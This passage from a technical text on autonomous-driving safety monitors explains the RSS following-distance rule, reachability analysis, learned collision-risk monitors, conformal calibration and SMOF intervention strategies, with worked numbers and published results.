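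Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. Its derivation compares the positions of the cars after both have stopped, which is enough if the front car brakes harder than the follower, as the original proof assumes. A follower that brakes harder than the front car can hit it while both are moving, even if the formula predicts that the follower would stop behind it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle behind it at 8 m/s². With the response time and acceleration used above, the original formula gives a negative distance, so it requires no gap. But the ego vehicle gets 2.4 metres closer to the front car before its harder braking starts to widen the gap again. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

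### The sideways rule

On a motorway, a car in the next lane is usually nearer than the following distance, but it poses no danger unless one of the two cars moves sideways. RSS therefore also defines a lateral distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. For the lateral distance, RSS assumes that the two cars accelerate sideways towards each other for the response time and then brake their sideways movement to zero. The distance is safe if at least a small gap μ would remain between them.

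For example, suppose one car drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a neighbour that is holding its lane. If the response time is 0.5 seconds, the sideways acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the sideways braking is 1 m/s² and μ is 10 centimetres, the cars need 0.79 metres between them.

The required response depends on which distance became too short last. When two cars drive side by side, the lengthways distance is already too short, so the danger begins when one drifts towards the other, and the cars must stop moving closer together. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways distance is already too short, so the follower must brake. For cars heading towards each other in one lane, RSS adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other, and requires the car on the wrong side to brake harder.

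### Forward reachable sets

RSS describes two cars in a lane with a few numbers. On a winding track with cones and several other vehicles, no short formula gives the boundary, so designers compute reachable sets instead. The forward reachable set contains every state the vehicle could be in after a given time.

The computation starts from a set of states rather than a single one, because measurements have errors. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a straight road, the sensors give its position to within half a metre and its speed as between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s, and it may accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The program advances the whole set by a short time step, using the extreme values of speed and acceleration, and repeats this until it reaches the chosen horizon. It does the same for the other road users. If the ego vehicle's sets never overlap theirs or any fixed obstacle, no collision can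 happen within the horizon, provided the model is right.

The sets grow quickly. In this example, the vehicle's possible positions cover 1 metre of road at the start, 2.4 metres after one second, 5.8 after two and 11.2 after three.

A program can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it encloses them in simple shapes such as boxes, a method called over-approximation. Each box contains the whole true set, so a result of "no overlap" is reliable, but an overlap may be a false alarm caused by the empty corners of the box. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, but when it points diagonally across the map, the smallest box aligned with the map's axes covers 19.8. Shorter time steps give a tighter enclosure but take longer to compute, and the monitor has to finish before the next command is due.

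### A reachability monitor on the F1/10 model car

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, a camera and a small computer, the NVIDIA Jetson TX2. Twenty times a second, the monitor took the controller's command and assumed that the car would follow it unchanged for one second. It had 25 milliseconds to compute the resulting boxes and check them against the track walls, the cones and the positions the other cars would reach if they kept their speed and direction. It began with ten time steps and, while time remained, halved the step and repeated the check with tighter boxes.

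If the last completed check found an overlap, a backup controller took over. This was a cautious version of a program that steers towards the widest gap, limited to 0.3 m/s and set to stop within half a metre of an obstacle. The original controller regained control only after 30 safe control periods, or 1.5 seconds.

Musau and colleagues tested the monitor on three controllers in a simulator. One tracked a fixed path, one steered towards gaps, and one was a neural network that steered from camera images. They varied the speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, the number of cars and the presence of obstacles, and ran each combination five times for one minute each. The numbers of runs with collisions, converted from percentages, were as follows.

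| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Path tracking | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap following | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The monitor saved the most runs for the path tracker and the second most for the neural network, which still crashed in a fifth of its runs. The gap follower did worse with the monitor than without it. All ten of its collisions happened at 0.5 m/s in the less crowded races, where it had not crashed without the monitor. This may be because the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so a backup limited to 0.3 m/s would have been in their way.

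These crashes are consistent with the mathematics, which guarantees only that the boxes contain every state the model allows. Musau and colleagues had not verified the backup controller, and the check does not show that the backup can still avoid a collision when it takes over. In later runs, they eliminated the remaining collisions by checking well over one second ahead, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

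The monitor ran fast enough on the car's own computer, taking about 10 milliseconds on average and missing its 25-millisecond deadline in at most 0.03 per cent of cases. Uncertainty was a bigger problem. When Musau and colleagues allowed the model's parameters to vary by 45 per cent instead of treating them as exact, the median area of the boxes grew from 2.9 to 47.7, and the neural network's share of the driving fell from 80 to 38 per cent. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, that share fell from 77 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

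A one-second horizon was long enough for a model car that could stop from 1.5 m/s within that time. The full-size car in the earlier example needs 2.7 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so the sets have much more time to grow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites RusTReach, which combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) warns that reachability analysis may need more memory and processing than a real-time system has available. For a small rover, it uses a simpler safety envelope that can limit speed and how close the rover gets to obstacles.

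### Working backwards from the collision

A backward computation starts from the collision and finds all the states that lead to it, so engineers can do most of the work before the vehicle drives. Computing forward would mean starting again from each new state.

Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s² and, for now, no delay. In the first tenth of a second of full braking it covers 1.96 metres, so from any smaller gap it will hit the obstacle within one step. It is then travelling at 19.2 m/s and covers another 1.88 metres in the next step, so from any gap below 3.84 metres it will hit the obstacle within two. Each further step adds a slightly shorter distance. After 25 steps the car has stopped, and the boundary settles at 25 metres, its braking distance. The formula v²/2a gives the same answer directly, but the stepwise method also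 works for vehicles and obstacles that have no such formula.

The general version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assigns each state a value: the worst breach of the safety condition that will occur even with the best possible commands. A negative value means that some sequence of commands keeps the vehicle safe. Engineers usually compute these values on a grid, which grows rapidly as quantities are added to the vehicle model. With six quantities, each divided into 100 intervals, the grid has a trillion cells. *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses six quantities and avoids the grid by training a network on recorded evasive manoeuvres to estimate the values. This makes the computation practical, but the boundary is an estimate rather than a proven limit.

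Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson (2020), in *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving*, kept the exact approach by using a simplified, linear model of a truck. Before the drive, they computed the set of states from which a lane-keeping manoeuvre would hold the truck within its lane despite bounded disturbances. During the drive, the monitor predicted the truck's possible states just one step ahead. If all of those states lay inside the stored set, it approved the command. Otherwise, it carried out the manoeuvre that it had found safe one step earlier. Since the monitor approves a command only if a safe manoeuvre will still be available afterwards, the truck should always have one.

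They simulated a 13.6-metre truck at 70 km/h on an empty road with a bend of 400 metres' radius, and deliberately gave it a faulty steering command. The monitor detected that the truck was about to leave the permitted set and braked at 3.3 m/s² with the wheels straight. But they had computed the set for a manoeuvre that steers along the lane, and its safety guarantee covers only that manoeuvre, not straight-line braking. Braking this way from 70 km/h takes 57 metres, and in the middle of such a bend the truck would end up about 4 metres off its line, in a lane 3.75 metres wide.

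Control engineers also compute invariant sets, which a vehicle never leaves once inside. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists these alongside inevitable collision states and predicted occupancies as ways to specify safety.

### A monitor with a long-term and a short-term check

The monitors described so far intervene at a single boundary. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) used two checks, so that the car could cross one limit without the backup taking over. The learned controller was a neural network, trained to imitate a conventional path-following program, that steered a simulated model racing car from one waypoint to the next.

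The long-term check tests whether the car can still reach the next waypoint at a permitted speed. Lin and colleagues used conditions that had been proved in advance with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so during the drive the monitor only has to evaluate some arithmetic. One condition keeps the waypoint within a curved corridor that starts at the car:

|k·(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.

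Here, x and y are the waypoint's distances ahead of the car and to its left, k is the curvature of the path and ε is the tolerance. On a straight path k is zero and the condition reduces to |y| < ε, so the waypoint must lie less than ε to either side of the line straight ahead of the car. The proof holds for any length of time, but its model ignores effects such as wheel slip. The model also measures everything relative to the car, so it doesn't include where the track ends.

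The short-term check covers the track edges and obstacles. It computes the forward reachable set for the proposed command over a limited horizon and looks for any overlap with a forbidden area. It can use a more detailed model of the car, but has to repeat the work in every cycle. The two results place the car in one of three zones:

| Zone | Short-term check | Long-term check | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
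| Green | Passes | Passes | Neural network |
| Yellow | Passes | Fails | Neural network, while the monitor prepares a recovery |
| Red | Fails | Either result | Fallback controller |

In the green zone, the monitor stores the predicted state and the command that leads to it. When the car enters the yellow zone, the monitor starts from the last stored state and tries commands close to the last safe one, looking for a next state that would pass both checks. If it finds several, it keeps the one nearest the waypoint. It repeats this in each cycle, building a chain of safe states alongside the car's actual path. If the car then reaches the red zone, the fallback controller steers towards the last state in the chain. The fallback is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem with the track edges and obstacles as limits.

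On an L-shaped track, the network drove well and the short-term check never failed, but the long-term check raised repeated alarms. Some came when the car had just passed a waypoint and had not yet received the next one, and others came when it was correcting its course too gently for the simple model. A monitor with only the long-term check would have switched to the fallback each time, needlessly. On two other tracks with unfamiliar bends, the car drove off the road when the network controlled it alone but stayed on the road with the monitor. In another test, with three moving obstacles, the fallback took over as the car passed the first, and the car hit none of them.

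The yellow zone roughly corresponds to a warning level and the red zone to a critical one. However, a car can be in the yellow zone while far from any collision, for example if it is pointing the wrong way on an empty track. A car in the red zone may already be unrecoverable, because the short-term check shows that the proposed command could lead to a collision, not that the fallback can still prevent one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that recovery depends on the sampling finding a safe state, and that they have not yet shown that the fallback's optimisation problem will always have a solution. The tests show that the second level prevents needless interventions, but they are demonstrations on a few tracks and give no failure rate.

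### Does a worst-case boundary guarantee safety?

The claim that a car obeying such a boundary will never hit the vehicle ahead rests on an argument by induction. In the RSS version, the premises are:

1. The drive begins with a safe gap.
2. The gap cannot shrink to nothing without first crossing the boundary, and the ego vehicle starts to brake within the response time ρ of the crossing.
3. The ego vehicle accelerates at no more than a during that time, then brakes at b_r or harder.
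4. The front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses.
5. The responses required towards different road users do not conflict.

The first four premises imply that the ego vehicle brakes without a collision until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. Either way, it is back in the situation of premise 1, so the same reasoning covers every later crossing. Premise 5 extends the result from one car to many. Each road user sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this could fail if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at once.

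The reasoning is largely undisputed, although Koopman and colleagues had to repair the formula for a follower with better brakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. The premises about roads and machines are more open to doubt. A car that cuts in violates premise 2, because the gap jumps across the boundary. Overheated brakes violate premise 3, and a front car that hits a fallen boulder violates premise 4. All the premises also depend on the monitor measuring the gap and the speeds correctly.

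A designer could make the premises almost always true by choosing extreme values, but the vehicle would then be too cautious to use. If the front car might stop instantly, the ego vehicle has to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. In Koopman and colleagues' calculations, a gap of 40.5 metres is enough at 25 m/s on a good road, and a lane of 4.5-metre cars spaced that way carries 2,000 an hour. At the 727 metres needed for the worst combination on ice, it carries about 120. Longer gaps may not even make the vehicle safer, since other drivers will move into them and put the ego vehicle back inside its boundary. Whatever gap it keeps, a car in the middle lane with traffic on all sides cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

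They respond by replacing the physical worst case with a reasonable one, and argue that regulators should set the values. This makes the rule usable but weakens the guarantee. The car will not cause a collision as long as others behave within the agreed limits, but it could still be in one. Koopman and colleagues would instead divide the vehicle's operating conditions into many small domains, such as a dry, flat motorway or a road with possible ice, and prove safety separately in each. The car could then follow at 40 metres on a dry road in July and leave a larger gap in January, when there may be ice. The uncertainty moves to the choice of domain, because a car that mistakes an icy bridge for a dry one will rely on a proof that does not apply there.

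The objection therefore applies to using one set of extreme values everywhere, not to the proof. Whatever limits a designer chooses, only measurements, not the proof, can establish how often real drivers and roads exceed them.

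## Learning the boundaries from driving data

A learned monitor estimates how likely a collision is, whereas a boundary computed from physics marks where one becomes possible. Designers train the monitor on recordings of drives with and without crashes, so that it learns to distinguish the moments before a crash from ordinary driving. They do not have to assume a worst-case braking rate, and the monitor can use information that a stopping-distance formula leaves out, such as the driving software's prediction of where a neighbouring car will go. However, the quality of the recordings limits how accurate the learned boundary can be, and any guarantee about it is at best probabilistic.

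### From recorded drives to an alarm

The method is to record drives, label them, train a predictor and set an alarm threshold. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, running in CARLA. They let Apollo drive for 12 hours on a highway where other cars cut in and brake, and for another 12 hours at a junction where other cars turn across its path. They saved the messages between Apollo's modules 20 times a second. These messages contain the obstacles Apollo has detected, their predicted paths, Apollo's planned path, and its steering and pedal commands.

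Cheng and colleagues labelled each saved moment, or frame, unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds, and safe otherwise. They trained a small neural network to turn the latest five frames into a score between 0 and 1, high for unsafe frames and low for safe ones. Computing a score takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They used drives kept out of training to choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, then tested the monitor on a further set of drives.

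These labels record what happened when the controller kept driving, not whether braking would have helped, so a car that can still stop and a car that cannot may both get the label "unsafe".

*SMARLA*, an earlier monitor by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), learned from labels on whole drives. One of its test cases was a highway controller that chooses among five actions by computing a Q-value for each, an estimate of the reward it will collect after taking that action. SMARLA rounds the Q-values into bands, so that states with similar Q-values count as the same state, and lists the rounded states that have occurred so far in the drive. From this list, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability that the drive will end in a collision. The training data for the highway contained 4,000 drives, 222 of them with a collision.

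SMARLA can raise its alarm based on the forest's average prediction or on either end of a confidence interval around it. The interval extends 1.96σ/√m to each side, where σ is the spread of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trees average 0.45 with a spread of 0.3. The interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the upper end triggers an alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the upper end because it gives the earliest alarms, though it also gives more false ones. The interval measures how precisely the average is estimated, not how accurate it is. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, the upper end would fall to 0.48 and no longer trigger an alarm, even without any new driving data.

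Across the highway problem and two simpler control problems, SMARLA predicted violations about halfway through a run, with a low false-alarm rate. But its list of states omits the order in which they occurred. Q-values also reflect only what the controller has learned, so a danger it never learned to avoid may not affect them.

### Two thresholds on one score

A designer can turn a single risk score into three classes by setting two thresholds. The numbers in this example are invented. A score below 0.3 means safe, a score from 0.3 to 0.8 means warning, and a higher score means critical. At the 0.3 threshold, the monitor flags 90 per cent of unsafe frames and 5 per cent of safe ones. At 0.8, it flags 60 per cent of unsafe frames and 0.5 per cent of safe ones. The table applies these rates to a million frames, first with one unsafe frame in a hundred and then with one in ten thousand.

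| Unsafe frames per million | Threshold | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 6,000 | 4,950 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 60 | 5,000 | 1.2% |

The monitor distinguishes the two kinds of frame equally well in every row. When collisions become rarer, false alarms outnumber correct ones because there are so many more safe frames to misclassify. A monitor tuned on simulated drives full of crashes will therefore look far more precise than it would on a real road.

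"Critical" also has a looser meaning here than in the earlier definition, because a score of 0.9 could belong to a car with plenty of room whose controller is not responding to an obstacle, or to a car that can no longer avoid a collision. Designers would need different labels to learn the classes as defined. They could run the simulator twice from each frame, braking immediately in one run and a cycle later in the other, and record which runs avoid the collision.

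Cheng and colleagues' results show how the rarity of unsafe frames lowers the share of flags that are correct. They set one threshold intended to flag 5 per cent of safe frames and a stricter one intended to flag 1 per cent. On the highway, where 3.8 per cent of test frames were unsafe, the looser threshold caught 48.9 per cent of the unsafe frames, and 21.7 per cent of its flags were correct. The stricter one caught 25.0 per cent, and 34.8 per cent of its flags were correct. At the junction, where 15.3 per cent of frames were unsafe, 71.1 per cent of the looser threshold's flags were correct. The highway figures also imply that the two thresholds flagged about 7 per cent and 1.9 per cent of safe frames there, both above the intended rates, so a threshold set on one batch of drives can miss its target on another.

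The looser threshold produced an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision. The reported per-drive precision implies that it also produced an alarm in 42 of the 50 drives that did not. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, so at least half of the warnings began in frames labelled safe. Some may have been early detections of real danger, while others may have been false alarms in drives that happened to end in a collision.

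Even so, the learned score did much better than two rule-based indicators, time to collision and RSS. Neither correctly flagged any unsafe frames on the highway. Part of the difference is that the test scored RSS on predicting Apollo's crashes up to three seconds ahead, while RSS specifies when a car must start braking.

### Choosing new scenarios from the monitor's errors

A learned monitor tends to miss the kinds of collision that were rare in its training drives. Recording more drives at random corrects this slowly, because most of them resemble drives the monitor already handles. EvoEye instead uses the monitor's errors to choose the next drives.

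Each scenario is a list of settings, 20 for the highway and 10 for the junction, such as the other cars' starting positions, their speeds and when they cut in. After each simulated drive, EvoEye calculates the monitor's average error, which is the difference between its score and the correct label (1 or 0), averaged over all the frames. It then picks an earlier scenario at random and examines the errors in similar ones. If these are large or vary widely, the next scenario will probably be a close neighbour of the one it picked. Otherwise, EvoEye is more likely to draw one from the whole range. After every 20 drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

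Cheng and colleagues compared this with choosing scenarios at random and with running AVFuzzer, a program that searches for crashes, giving each method six hours of simulation. They tested each resulting monitor on the unsafe frames that the original monitor had missed. The table shows the percentage each monitor caught at the looser threshold.

| How the new scenarios were chosen | Highway | Junction |
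|---|---|---|
| By the monitor's errors (EvoEye) | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| At random | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| By searching for crashes (AVFuzzer) | 12.9% | 30.2% |

Searching for crashes helped least, perhaps because the monitor could already detect many of the crashes the search found. The gain from EvoEye was smaller on the ordinary highway test drives. The share of unsafe frames caught rose from 48.9 to 56.4 per cent, and three-quarters of the flags were still false. The new scenarios came from the same two situations as the test drives, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform in other situations.

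### Braking on RiskMonitor's alarms

EvoEye's monitor only gives warnings. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also connected a learned monitor to the brakes. Their RiskMonitor monitors a camera-based end-to-end planner, which represents each road user and its own plan as tokens (lists of numbers). One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these tokens, while RiskMonitor-G also uses the planner's explicit predictions, including how far each road user will be from the ego vehicle at half-second steps up to three seconds ahead. Neither version requires any change to the planner.

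Xiong and colleagues first trained and tested both versions on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded real drives. The planners did not control the car in these recordings, so the labels describe plans rather than actual crashes. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within a metre of where another road user actually went. Between 7 and 8 per cent of the plans from four planners counted as collisions.

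False alarms were frequent. RiskMonitor-G detected between 34 and 54 per cent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, when one false alarm was allowed every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent when one was allowed every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues point out that a tolerable rate, such as one an hour, cannot be measured on the 50 minutes of test driving that nuScenes provides.

RiskMonitor also misses some collisions because its planner has not detected the object. In 11 to 21 per cent of the colliding plans, the planner had not detected the object it would have hit. For UniAD, one of the four planners, RiskMonitor-G caught 78.8 per cent of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5 per cent of those with undetected objects, at a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of harmless plans.

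Xiong and colleagues ran the braking test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images from recordings of real streets and places another vehicle on a collision course. They retrained the monitors on simulated drives and tested each on streets it had not seen. At the first alarm, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and kept the brakes on until the run ended. For comparison, they tried a fixed rule that brakes when the planner's own predictions overlap with its plan. Each column of the table gives collision rates from 1,000 runs with UniAD.

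| Other vehicle | No monitor | Fixed rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The fixed rule did almost as well as RiskMonitor-G against stationary vehicles and vehicles approaching from the side. About nine-tenths of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over the rule came from the head-on runs, in which the simpler RiskMonitor-T did even better. Many of those runs ended in a collision whichever monitor was on, perhaps because a car that stops is still in the oncoming vehicle's path.

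In the test, the alarms often came early enough for braking to work. But NeuroNCAP contains only dangerous scenarios, so the test does not measure how often the alarms would cause needless stops in normal traffic. Such stops would be a hazard on a motorway, and RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6 and 20 per cent of harmless moments in the scenes used to set the thresholds.

### Widening a margin by past errors

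The results for EvoEye and RiskMonitor are measured rates and do not guarantee performance on the next drive. Conformal calibration provides a limited guarantee. The designer collects a predictor's past errors, finds a value that most of them did not exceed, and widens the safety margin by that amount.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, used this method to protect adaptive cruise controllers without training them further. The safety rule requires a gap of 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, or 33 metres at 20 m/s. Every tenth of a second, a filter predicts the result of the controller's command under eight vehicle models, which differ in mass, slope and response to the pedals. If any model predicts too short a gap, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the gap long enough under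 all eight. If no command does, it brakes as hard as it can.

To set the margin, Zhou and colleagues compared a predictor's output with 500 recorded steps and sorted the errors by size. They used the 451st smallest error, which was 0.092. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 451st is therefore at least 451 in 501, or 90 per cent. Adding this margin to the safety rule increases the required gap by about 9 centimetres.

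With the margin added to an otherwise identical filter, the car kept the required gap throughout 2,102 of 2,400 simulated drives, up from 1,993, an increase of 4.54 percentage points. Neither version of the filter allowed a collision. In a separate set of 2,400 drives, cars with unfiltered controllers collided 904 times.

A competing filter with no statistical margin kept 2,375 of those 2,400 drives safe, more than any conformal version. The best conformal version, which updated its margin during the drive, kept 2,262 safe. The competing filter lets the spare distance beyond the required gap shrink by at most a fifth per step, so it slows the car progressively as the gap approaches the limit.

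The conformal guarantee covers one step at a time. It assumes that errors on the road follow the same distribution as the recorded errors, or one that differs from it by a known amount, which is subtracted from the 90 per cent. It also assumes that the command the vehicle finally carries out, including emergency braking, satisfies the widened rule under the same predictor that produced the errors. A single error can affect both the gap and the speed on which the required gap depends, so the margin also has to be 1.8 times as large, or about 17 centimetres. The default filter did not meet this condition because it used the smaller margin.

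Covering a whole drive is much harder than covering single steps. In one test, the limit covered 97 per cent of independently sampled steps, but none of 120 drives stayed within it throughout. This happened because the predictor assumes the car ahead keeps its speed. When that car brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, which alone produces an error more than four times the limit. Large errors therefore occur together, when the gap is closing. About 79 per cent of the 120 drives still kept the required gap, but this result does not follow from the guarantee.

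### Forecasting violations on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary conformal calibration loses its guarantee when driving conditions change. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used an adaptive version that adjusts the margin throughout the drive. They wrote the safety property in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a period of time. In their tests, the car had to stay more than a set distance from every obstacle for the next five steps. The robustness of this condition is the smallest distance to any obstacle over those steps minus the set distance, so a negative value means a violation.

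A neural network forecasts the car's next five positions from its last five. The monitor computes the robustness of the forecast and raises an alarm if the robustness is smaller than a margin C. For example, if the car must stay at least 0.3 metres from a wall and the network forecasts a closest approach of 0.5 metres, the robustness is 0.2. The monitor would then raise an alarm if C were 0.25, but not if it were 0.15.

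The monitor sets the margin C from a percentile of its past errors, initially the 90th. Once the true distances are known, it checks whether the forecast was too optimistic by more than C. If so, it raises the percentile. If not, it lowers the percentile by one-ninth as much. The increases and decreases therefore balance when one forecast in ten is too optimistic by more than C.

This gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the number of failed forecasts can be at most a tenth of all forecasts plus 21. Over 200 steps, the longest a drive could last in one of their tests, that allows up to 41 failures, which could all occur in the same sharp bend. The guarantee also requires the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, which Lin and colleagues assume are known.

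They tested the monitor on a simulated F1/10 model car in a hallway and on a race car in traffic, both steered by neural networks. To create unfamiliar inputs for the model car, they removed 5 of its 21 lidar rays or added noise to them. For the race car, which had trained with one other vehicle on the track, they used up to five. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the percentage of its alarms that were correct.

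| Monitor | Missing lidar rays | Noisy lidar | More traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no margin | 48 / 100 | 79 / 97 | 82 / 71 |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 56 / 85 | 90 / 79 | 90 / 67 |
| Adaptive margin | 56 / 92 | 96 / 61 | 97 / 54 |
| Adaptive margin and extra forecasters | 94 / 76 | 98 / 79 | 98 / 59 |

The extra forecasters in the last row are networks trained on situations that the original forecaster predicted badly. During the drive, the monitor switches to the network whose training data best match the car's recent motion. With lidar rays missing, the adaptive margin predicted no more violations than the ordinary margin, and nearly all the improvement came from the extra forecasters. But the monitor had already learned from drives with the same fault. On the first drive in a new situation, it has to rely on the margin alone.

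### Margins that adapt to traffic

A margin can also change before any forecast has failed, in response to the traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each drive a safety budget, which the car uses up by getting close to other vehicles. At each step, the highest risk that the monitor will accept is

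τ = (B − C) ÷ (T − t) × g.

B is the total budget, C is the part already used, and T − t is the number of steps left. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the controller proposes an action with a risk above τ, the monitor replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

For example, a budget of 10 over 100 steps allows a risk of 0.1 per step at the start. If the car has used 7 after 40 steps, 3 remain for 60 steps, and the limit falls to 0.05. In dense traffic, with g at 0.5, it would halve again to 0.025. But if the car uses nothing in the first 90 steps, the limit rises to 1 for the last ten, unless g reduces it. That is ten times the starting limit, and a quiet start does little to justify the added danger.

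Tomashevskiy proves that every action the monitor allows stays within the current limit and that the total stays within the budget. The proof requires an acceptable fallback action in every state, but a car boxed in by traffic may not have one. It also requires correct risk estimates. The limit and budget apply to closeness to other vehicles rather than to collisions.

In four highway-env tasks with changing traffic, the average collision rate fell from 8.22 per cent without the monitor to 0.69 per cent with it. Because the baseline had no monitor, this result does not show how much of the reduction came from adapting the limit. Zhou and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive margins for their cruise-control filter on 180 test drives. A fixed margin chosen on earlier drives kept 162 of them safe, and a margin that adapted during the drive kept 158 safe, a difference small enough to be due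 to chance.

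## Matching interventions to states

A safety strategy assigns an intervention to every warning and critical state. The easiest strategy to write stops the car in all of them, but such a car may never park or finish a trip. *Synergistic Simplex*, a 2026 paper on a Simplex variant, reports simulated runs in which emergency braking prevented the collision but the car completed none of its routes, partly because the experimenters ended each run once the car had stopped. Designers therefore look for strategies that are safe but also permissive enough for the vehicle to do its job.

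### From a hazard to an invariant

SMOF includes a method for finding such strategies. It begins with a hazard analysis called HAZOP-UML, in which designers draw diagrams of the robot's mission and apply guide words such as "no" or "other than" to each step. Applying "other than" to loading a map, for example, leads them to consider that the operator might load the wrong one. For the airport robot that measures runway lamps, Masson applied the guide words to 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 possible deviations. Only 97 were harmful, and they reduced to ten hazards. A monitor could deal with four, and operating rules or the robot's mechanical structure had to cover the rest.

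Each of the four then has to become an invariant over quantities the monitor can observe, which may mean rewording it. One hazard was that the robot might block the runway during an emergency landing. Masson rejected having the robot drive itself off the runway, because engineers would have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and actuators for that purpose. An operator could fetch the robot instead, but only if he could find it in the dark. The invariant therefore became that the robot must not move while its communication link is down, and the matching rule stops it as soon as the link fails.

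### Preconditions, effects and two tests

The designers also list the available interventions and describe each by its effect and its preconditions. An effect removes some of the steps the vehicle could otherwise take. Braking, for example, prevents the speed from rising to the next band. A static precondition concerns the current state. For example, a lock can keep an arm from extending only if the arm is still folded. A sequential precondition concerns the previous state. For example, some brakes work in time only if the vehicle has just entered the margin.

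Stopping is not always the safest intervention. Masson cites research that found most accidents between people and robots involved a robot crushing someone against an object. A robot that shut down at that moment would keep the person pinned.

A strategy has to pass two tests, which SMOF expresses in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures:

- Safety: AG ¬cata. In every state that the vehicle can reach, the catastrophic condition is false.
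- Universal permissiveness: AG EF s, for every non-catastrophic state s. Wherever the vehicle is, some future still leads to s.

A weaker version of permissiveness, EF s, requires only that the vehicle can reach s from its starting state. It therefore accepts interventions that the vehicle cannot undo, such as a permanent stop.

The model checker NuSMV runs the tests by exploring every path through the finite model. SMOF does not have to submit every possible strategy to it, because a branch-and-bound algorithm builds strategies one warning state at a time and, when a partial strategy fails, drops every strategy that extends it. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* mentions an alternative that treated the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary. The laboratory abandoned this approach because of its performance.

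### A car in front of a wall

A small invented example shows the difference between the tests. A car manoeuvres in a car park at up to 5 m/s, forwards and in reverse, and must not exceed 1.4 m/s within 2 metres of a wall. Its speed is slow (up to 1.4 m/s, including standstill) or fast. The gap to the wall is short (under 2 metres), medium (2 to 6 metres) or long. In one step the speed can switch bands, but the gap can move only to a neighbouring band. The medium band is wide enough for a full stop, because a car at 5 m/s stops in about 3.1 metres, including the distance it travels during one 0.1-second monitor cycle and a 0.2-second brake delay.

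These bands make six states. The state with high speed and a short gap is catastrophic, and both states with a long gap are safe. The other three are warning states, because the car could reach the catastrophic state in one step.

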